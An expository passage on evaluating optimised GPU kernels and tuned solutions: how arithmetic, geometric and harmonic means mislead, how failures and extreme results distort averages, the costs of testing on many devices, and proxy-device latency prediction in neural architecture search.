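GLM-5's arithmetic mean is eight times its geometric mean, and most of its kernels were less than twice as fast as PyTorch. A quarter of the tasks had speedups above 5.5. For the arithmetic mean to reach 22, that quarter must have averaged about 80 or more and supplied at least 90% of the total. Sonnet has the higher arithmetic mean, GLM-5 has the higher geometric mean, and their medians are nearly equal, so these results don't clearly favour either model.

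The choice of mean can decide whether a result counts as a gain. When GPT-5.4 revised one kernel over ten rounds, the arithmetic mean of its speedups over PyTorch was 1.171, indicating that its kernels were 17% faster, but the geometric mean was 0.999, or no faster.

Zeng and colleagues report both the arithmetic and geometric means because earlier papers used different ones. The paper on CUDA-L1, an earlier system, reports only an arithmetic mean, which is 3.55 on the same tasks. LLM4LLM's arithmetic mean is 22.157, but it mostly reflects the extreme cases. Without CUDA-L1's geometric mean or individual results, readers cannot tell which system is typically faster.

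### What an average conceals

Leaving failures out of an average can give a kernel a higher score for crashing than for running slowly. If kernel A crashed on the third target instead of running at half speed, its mean over the other two would be 2.5 (arithmetic), 2.0 (geometric) or 1.6 (harmonic), all higher than B's 1.5. The generalisation gap has the same weakness.

Averaging speedups over only the solved tasks can make a weaker set of results look better. In the LLM4LLM experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 63 of the 100 tasks with one attempt each, and its geometric mean speedup over those tasks was 1.079. With ten rounds of revision, it solved all 100 and the number of kernels faster than PyTorch rose from 35 to 62, but the geometric mean fell to 1.063. Counting each failure as a speedup of 1, as if the user went back to PyTorch, lowers the first mean to 1.049, below the second. This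 is fair if the program detects the failure. If a kernel silently returns wrong numbers, no speedup can represent the damage, so the failure has to be reported separately.

One extreme target can dominate a mean. In a set of 100 tasks, replacing one speedup of 1 with 374, the figure for GPT-5.5's ReLU shortcut, raises the arithmetic mean by 3.7 but the geometric mean by only 6%. A strong result can also cancel out a weak one. *Mojo* (2025), a study of a new programming language, divides its programs' performance by that of the GPU maker's own language and takes the arithmetic mean. For one chemistry program, Mojo was faster than CUDA on the Nvidia GPU but far slower than HIP on the AMD one. The paper warns that the resulting high score is misleading.

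The choice of targets also weights the combined score, even when nobody sets weights explicitly. Suppose a test of kernels A and B adds two GPUs very similar to the first. A's speedups become 4, 4, 4, 1 and 0.5, which raises its geometric mean from 1.26 to 2, well above B's 1.5. Averaging within each group of similar GPUs first, and then across the groups, would prevent this.

Targets with no room for improvement pull every kernel's average towards 1. If seven such targets are added to the original three, the geometric means become 1.07 for A and 1.13 for B, and B's lead shrinks from 19% to 5%. A low average may therefore mean that a kernel is poor or that many baselines were already close to the hardware's limit. The share of the roofline that each baseline reaches helps to distinguish the two cases.

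### What a readable report contains

A report should begin with a table of results by target. This invented example shows a kernel after a search that used two input shapes on one GPU:

| Target | Used in the search | Baseline | Kernel | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100, 512 rows | Yes | 12 ms | 6 ms | 2.00 |
| A100, 2,048 rows | Yes | 40 ms | 25 ms | 1.60 |
| A100, 37 rows | No | 10 ms | 8 ms | 1.25 |
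| MI250, 512 rows | No | 15 ms | 20 ms | 0.75 |
| MI250, 37 rows | No | 11 ms | Wrong answer | None |

The kernel's speedup is much larger on the seen targets than on the unseen ones, which the overall geometric mean of 1.32 across the four correct results does not show. On the seen targets, the kernel was correct on both, with a geometric mean speedup of 1.79 and a minimum of 1.60. On the unseen targets, it was correct on two of three, and those two had a geometric mean of 0.97 and a minimum of 0.75. The kernel is specialised for the A100, given the slower unseen results, and it has a bug, given the incorrect one.

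The table should include the running times so that readers can calculate any mean, apply their own weights or substitute a newer baseline. The report should also state which summary statistic it uses, how it counts failures and how it measures running times. AgentKernelArena records how it timed the original and the new kernel, and AMD advises treating a speedup as suspect if the two methods differ.

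With dozens of targets, a chart can be easier to read than a table. Sewall and colleagues recommend sorting each program's efficiencies from highest to lowest and plotting them as a line. A specialised program's line starts high and drops steeply, while a general one's stays fairly level. The point where a line reaches zero shows how many platforms the program failed on. *Performance Portability of Out-of-Kernel Optimizations on GPUs* (2026), a study of software that screens molecules for drug discovery, instead uses a grid showing the efficiency of every version on every platform, with unsupported combinations in grey and the harmonic and arithmetic means underneath.

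## What testing on more targets costs and how targets are chosen

Every target added to a table of results takes time on a device. The number of evaluations in a search is

evaluations = candidates × targets × repetitions

A search that scores 1,000 candidate kernels once on each of six GPUs needs 6,000 evaluations. Timing each kernel five times per GPU to average out noise raises that to 30,000, and most of those runs test candidates that turn out to be poor.

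### Testing in two stages

Scoring all 1,000 candidates on one GPU and only the best 20 on the other five takes 1,000 + 20 × 5 = 1,100 evaluations, less than a fifth of the 6,000 needed to score every candidate on all six. However, the first stage can eliminate a kernel that performs well on every GPU. For example, a kernel that is 10% faster than average on all six is eliminated if 20 others are 15% faster on the first GPU, even if those 20 are slow on the other five.

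Suppose the candidates' general quality has a standard deviation of 5%, and each GPU adds an independent deviation of 10%. The best generalist among 1,000 candidates is then about 16% faster than average overall. But a candidate has to be about 23% faster on the first GPU to reach the top 20, so the best generalist has only a 25% chance of getting through. The expected loss is much smaller than this suggests, because other good candidates do get through:

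| Plan | Evaluations | Expected gain on a new GPU |
|---|---|---|
| All candidates on one GPU | 1,000 | 7.2% |
| Best 20 also on five others | 1,100 | 11.4% |
| Best 100 also on five others | 1,500 | 12.1% |
| All candidates on all six | 6,000 | 12.6% |

These approximate figures assume that the first GPU is as good a guide as any other. For example, if only small blocks fit in its on-chip memory, the first stage removes every kernel with large blocks, even those that are fast on the other five GPUs.

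A first stage that tests only part of the job can also mislead. *FASTKERNELS* (Oliaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) scored kernels in isolation and inside complete AI models. On isolated tasks of every size, the coding agent Claude Code matched or beat KDA, a system that adds planning and review steps to the same language model. The researchers then put the kernels into 11 complete models and dropped any kernel that crashed a model or ruined its output. KDA's remaining kernels gave valid results in all 11 models and Claude Code's in only six, so selecting agents by the isolated test would have eliminated the one that worked better in complete models.

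### What searches cost

Sim and colleagues cite an estimate of $800 to $1,400 and 250 to 500 kilowatt-hours for one FunSearch run. Coding agents that work for hours on each kernel cost far more. The five agents that Oliaro and colleagues tested together used 6,900 agent-hours and 42 billion tokens. The longest-running agents needed 1,763 to 2,512 hours each for 133 tasks, so the researchers scored agents on only 11 of the benchmark's 47 AI models. They also used only one type of GPU and warn that rankings may differ on other types.

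Most of this time goes into writing and revising kernels. Three of the agents spent a median of 6 to 12 hours on each task, while the isolated speed test runs a finished kernel only 60 times per test case. Testing the speed of finished kernels on a second type of GPU should therefore add little time, but repeating the whole search on six types would take about 41,000 agent-hours.

In solver tuning, by contrast, proposing a new parameter setting takes almost no time, but each evaluation can run for minutes, so it matters more how a developer divides the runs.

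### Dividing runs among instances

The variance formula in the first section assumes an even spread of runs over instances. Suppose a developer instead runs instance i nᵢ times, for N runs in total. The random errors of the runs still average out over all N, but each instance's own deviation enters the score with a weight of nᵢ/N. If all the deviations are independent, then

variance = σ²(within) / N + σ²(across) · Σ (nᵢ/N)²

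Only the last sum depends on how the developer divides the runs. Moving one run from an instance with a runs to an instance with b runs changes a² + b² by 2(b − a + 1), which is negative whenever a exceeds b by more than 1, so it is best to spread the runs as evenly as possible. With K instances, the sum is then 1/K, as in the earlier formula. Liu and colleagues prove in their 2019 work on solver tuning that even spreading is best for any number of runs and instances.

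With a standard deviation of 10 across instances and 5 within them, 20 runs give these standard errors:

| Division of the 20 runs | Standard error |
|---|---|
| One run on each of 20 instances | 2.5 |
| Four runs on each of five instances | 4.6 |
| 16 runs on one instance, one on each of four others | 8.1 |

With only five instances, even an unlimited number of runs would leave an error of 4.5.

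Liu and colleagues checked the theory on data from 500 settings in each of four tuning problems. Spreading runs evenly across instances was the most accurate method overall, and its advantage was largest when there were few runs. The error was low and stable once the number of runs reached about half the number of instances. They therefore advise against always using as many runs and instances as possible, and suggest adjusting both during the search.

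Devices differ from instances in that each new one costs money or set-up time before the first run. If adding a target costs as much as c runs, the most accurate estimate for a given budget comes from

runs per target = √c · σ(within) / σ(across)

With the standard deviations above, a GPU should get five runs if adding it costs as much as 100 runs. If adding a target costs nothing extra, one run per target is best.

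### Why similar targets add little

The calculations so far assume independent targets, but two GPUs of the same generation tend to favour the same kernels. If the deviations on k targets each have a standard deviation of e, and every pair has a correlation of r, the variance of their average is

e² · (1 + (k − 1)r) / k

In the first section's example of 100 equally good candidates, averaging over four independent devices halved the winner's apparent gain from 25% to 12.5%. If the deviations on four GPUs have a correlation of 0.8, their average has a standard deviation of 9.2% and the apparent gain is still about 23%. The four similar GPUs reduce the apparent gain as much as 4 / (1 + 3 × 0.8), or about 1.2, independent ones would. Adding more GPUs with the same correlation cannot raise this number above 1.25, so testing on two unrelated GPUs reduces the apparent gain more than testing on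 any number of similar ones.

Whether the 23% gain is real depends on where the kernel will run. The expected gain is about 22% on a fifth GPU of the same kind and zero on an unrelated GPU.

### Using one device in place of many

If two devices rank candidates in almost the same order, a developer can save money by measuring on only one of them. Researchers have studied this idea closely in neural architecture search, which automates the design of neural networks. The usual goal is to find the most accurate design whose latency, the time it takes to process an input, stays below a limit. Of these two measures, only latency depends on the device.

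Lu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *One Proxy Device Is Enough for Hardware-Aware Neural Architecture Search*, estimate that measuring one design takes about 20 seconds, so measuring the 10,000 designs that a typical search considers takes more than 50 hours. They propose searching on one proxy device and reusing the results on other devices. If the proxy and another device rank all designs identically by latency, then for every latency limit on the proxy, some limit on the other device admits exactly the same designs, so the best designs are also the same.

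The researchers measured 10,000 designs on four tablets and found rank correlations above 0.98 for every pair. The roofline partly explains this agreement, because if arithmetic speed limits every design on both devices, switching devices multiplies all the ideal running times by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged. The rankings agreed less well across different kinds of hardware. One tablet's ranking had a correlation of 0.78 with a desktop processor's and 0.72 with a desktop GPU's, and the designs found on those machines were far from the best on the tablet.

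Lu and colleagues therefore recommend first measuring 30 to 50 designs on both devices, which takes 10 to 17 minutes per device at 20 seconds per design. If the correlation is below about 0.9, these measurements can help correct the proxy's latency predictions for the new device. The claim in their title that one proxy is enough depends on this correction.

Later work shows how much such results depend on the choice of test devices. Akhauri and Abdelfattah (2024) argue in *On Latency Predictors for Neural Architecture Search* that earlier studies picked test devices that closely resembled the training devices. On one such set, predictions from a method called HELP had a rank correlation of 0.95 with measured latencies. The correlation was only 0.41 on a set chosen for low similarity, and between 0.51 and 0.75 on four more sets that an algorithm had assembled to keep training and test devices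 dissimilar. Akhauri and Abdelfattah's own predictor reached 0.86 to 0.97 on these five dissimilar sets, using the same 20 measurements from each new device, so a better method recovered much of the lost accuracy. On a different collection of designs, however, its correlation was only 0.58 on the set chosen for low similarity.

They also found that more training data from similar devices sometimes made predictions worse, most clearly when all the training devices were GPUs. *Multi-Predict* (2023), an earlier paper by the same researchers, reports that simply using the latencies of one highly correlated device usually beat adapting a predictor trained on many devices. When the researchers removed highly correlated devices from the training set, the adapted predictor's performance fell sharply.

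### When a good ranking is not enough

The best design on one device can exceed another device's limits even when the two devices rank designs by latency almost identically. In *Rank Portability Does Not Imply Feasibility Portability*, Shu (2026) first confirmed that the correction method works. Starting from a Pixel 3 phone, it raised the rank correlations with three other devices from 0.62–0.87 to 0.86–0.97. Shu then used published measurements of 10,000 language-model designs, with an RTX 3080 GPU as the proxy for 12 other processors. The latency correlations were 0.951 to 0.996, but the best design within the proxy's latency and energy limits exceeded the other processor's matching limits in 33 to 100% of the test conditions. For an A6000 GPU, which had a correlation of 0.996, this happened in two-thirds of the conditions.

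One reason may be that larger designs tend to be better but slower, so the best design that meets a limit usually only just meets it, and a small difference between devices can make it exceed the limit. Shu's test is also stricter than the original claim, which concerned latency alone. Lu and colleagues' procedure ends by measuring the selected designs on the real device, which would reveal any that were too slow. A proxy can therefore replace the first stage of testing, but the last stage still requires the real device.

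Averages over devices can hide such failures. In another of Shu's experiments, a selection method broke the limits in 0%, 12% and 15% of its choices on the three devices, but its overall rate of 9.06% seems to satisfy a 10% requirement.

Predicted speeds raise a similar problem. *Searching on a Budget* (2025) used HELP's latency predictions to choose designs for an iPhone 13 mini, and in nine of ten search runs the chosen design was slower than predicted. The selection effect would produce this pattern, because a search for fast designs favours those whose latency the predictor underestimates.

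Other methods estimate a solution's speed on a device without running the solution on it. *Local Zero-Shot Latency Prediction for Low-End GPUs* (2026) describes how to restrict a powerful GPU so that it imitates weaker ones, which are then not needed. Estimates made on two host GPUs differed by 13% on average, too much to confirm a 5% gain. Stevens and Klöckner (2019), in *A mechanism for balancing accuracy and scope in cross-machine black-box GPU performance*, instead predict a kernel's running time from counts of its operations. Small test programs, run once on each GPU, determine how long each kind of operation takes. A developer can then compare many versions of a kernel without timing each one. Accuracy becomes harder to achieve as a model covers more kinds of calculation and more devices.

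### Choosing targets by use, diversity or difficulty

Targets that reflect actual use give the best estimate of the benefit to users. *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Atrex-Bench, a benchmark based on records from Alibaba clusters with more than 10,000 AI chips. It covers 30 operations with 440 input shapes and weights each operation by its share of processing time. The top five operations carry about 64% of the weight. The main attention operation has 25 of the shapes and 36% of the weight, but a plain average over the shapes would give it 6%. A normalisation operation with 56 shapes would get 13% instead of 2.5%. With a plain average, an agent could therefore score well by speeding up an operation that takes little processing time.

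These weights describe one company's recent workload, and another company's may differ. Weighting by use can also hide rare failures. A kernel that crashes on one request in a thousand loses almost nothing in the score but may be unacceptable in a public service.

Choosing diverse targets helps to find such failures. Oliaro and colleagues selected test cases for both diversity and frequency. They recorded 12.4 million calls to the operations in their 11 AI models and merged the duplicates into 87,700 distinct cases. For each operation, they kept up to five cases: the smallest, median and largest inputs, then the most frequent of the rest. This left 582 cases to test.

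The contents of test inputs need to be chosen as carefully as their shapes. In a layer that sends each token to a few of 128 subnetworks, random text and real requests shared only four of their 16 busiest subnetworks. A kernel tuned on random text would therefore be optimised for a different distribution of work from the one real requests produce.

To choose devices, a developer can measure a few dozen candidate solutions on every available machine, calculate how strongly the results correlate between machines, and keep the machines with low correlations. Four GPUs with a pairwise correlation of 0.2 provide as much evidence as 2.5 independent GPUs, about twice as much as four with a correlation of 0.8.

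Difficult targets are good at exposing weaknesses, but average performance on them is a poor guide to performance in typical use. HELP's correlation was 0.41 on devices chosen for being unlike its training devices and 0.95 on devices that resembled them. Neither figure predicts how well it would do on a randomly chosen user's device. A benchmark that includes deliberately difficult targets should therefore report results on them separately from results on targets that represent normal use.

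### Secret targets and reproducible results

Targets stop being useful as tests once developers have tuned for them, which is a reason to keep some secret and replace them from time to time. Atrex-Bench hides the hardware limit used for scoring and the origin of each operation, so an agent cannot look up the original kernel by name. But agents can read all the input shapes, so their scores do not measure how their kernels would handle unfamiliar shapes.

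Keeping the targets secret makes results harder to check, because outsiders cannot repeat the test. Replacing the targets makes old and new scores hard to compare. Yang and colleagues plan to update their benchmark as the workload changes and to keep numbered versions so that others can reproduce older results. Organisers with a hidden set could publish it when they replace it. They could also run a few old kernels on the new set to see how the scores compare. If the previous best kernel had a speedup of 1.5 on the old set but 1.2 on the new one, a new kernel with a speedup of 1.3 on the new set is an improvement.

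Baselines also change over time. Oliaro and colleagues track the production software they use as a baseline, and its speed on the median AI model drifted by 1 to 9% in four months. A kernel with a 5% advantage could lose it in that time. They fix the software version for each release of their benchmark, which keeps scores comparable but gradually makes them outdated.

### One generalist, several specialists or fresh tuning

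A single generalist is the best choice when developers cannot find out where their solution will run, or when conditions change too quickly for them to respond. Best-Fit is an example of a generalist in online bin packing.

A set of specialists works well if a program can recognise accurately, and with little computation, which one to use, for instance from the GPU model or the size of a matrix. Suppose the right specialist takes 20% less time than the generalist, and the wrong one takes 50% more. The set saves time on average only if the program chooses correctly in more than 50/70, or about 71%, of cases. If the wrong specialist can give incorrect answers, the program also needs a safe general version for any input that no specialist was built to handle.

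Fresh tuning on each target is worthwhile when it saves more time than it takes. If tuning takes 24 hours and cuts running time by 10%, it saves that much time once the program has done work that would have taken 240 hours at the old speed. A company running the program on 1,000 identical GPUs reaches that point in about 15 minutes, but someone who runs it for an hour a week would need more than four years.

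Sharing part of the work between devices greatly reduces the machine time needed to tune afresh for each one. Lu and colleagues compare how long several methods of neural architecture search take. MNasNet, an early method, takes 6,912 machine-hours for each device. Once-for-All takes 1,200 hours to train one large network that contains all the candidate designs, and then needs only latency measurements for each new device. If these take 27 hours per device, 100 devices take about 3,900 hours, plus the one-time work of predicting accuracy, compared with 691,200 hours for MNasNet.
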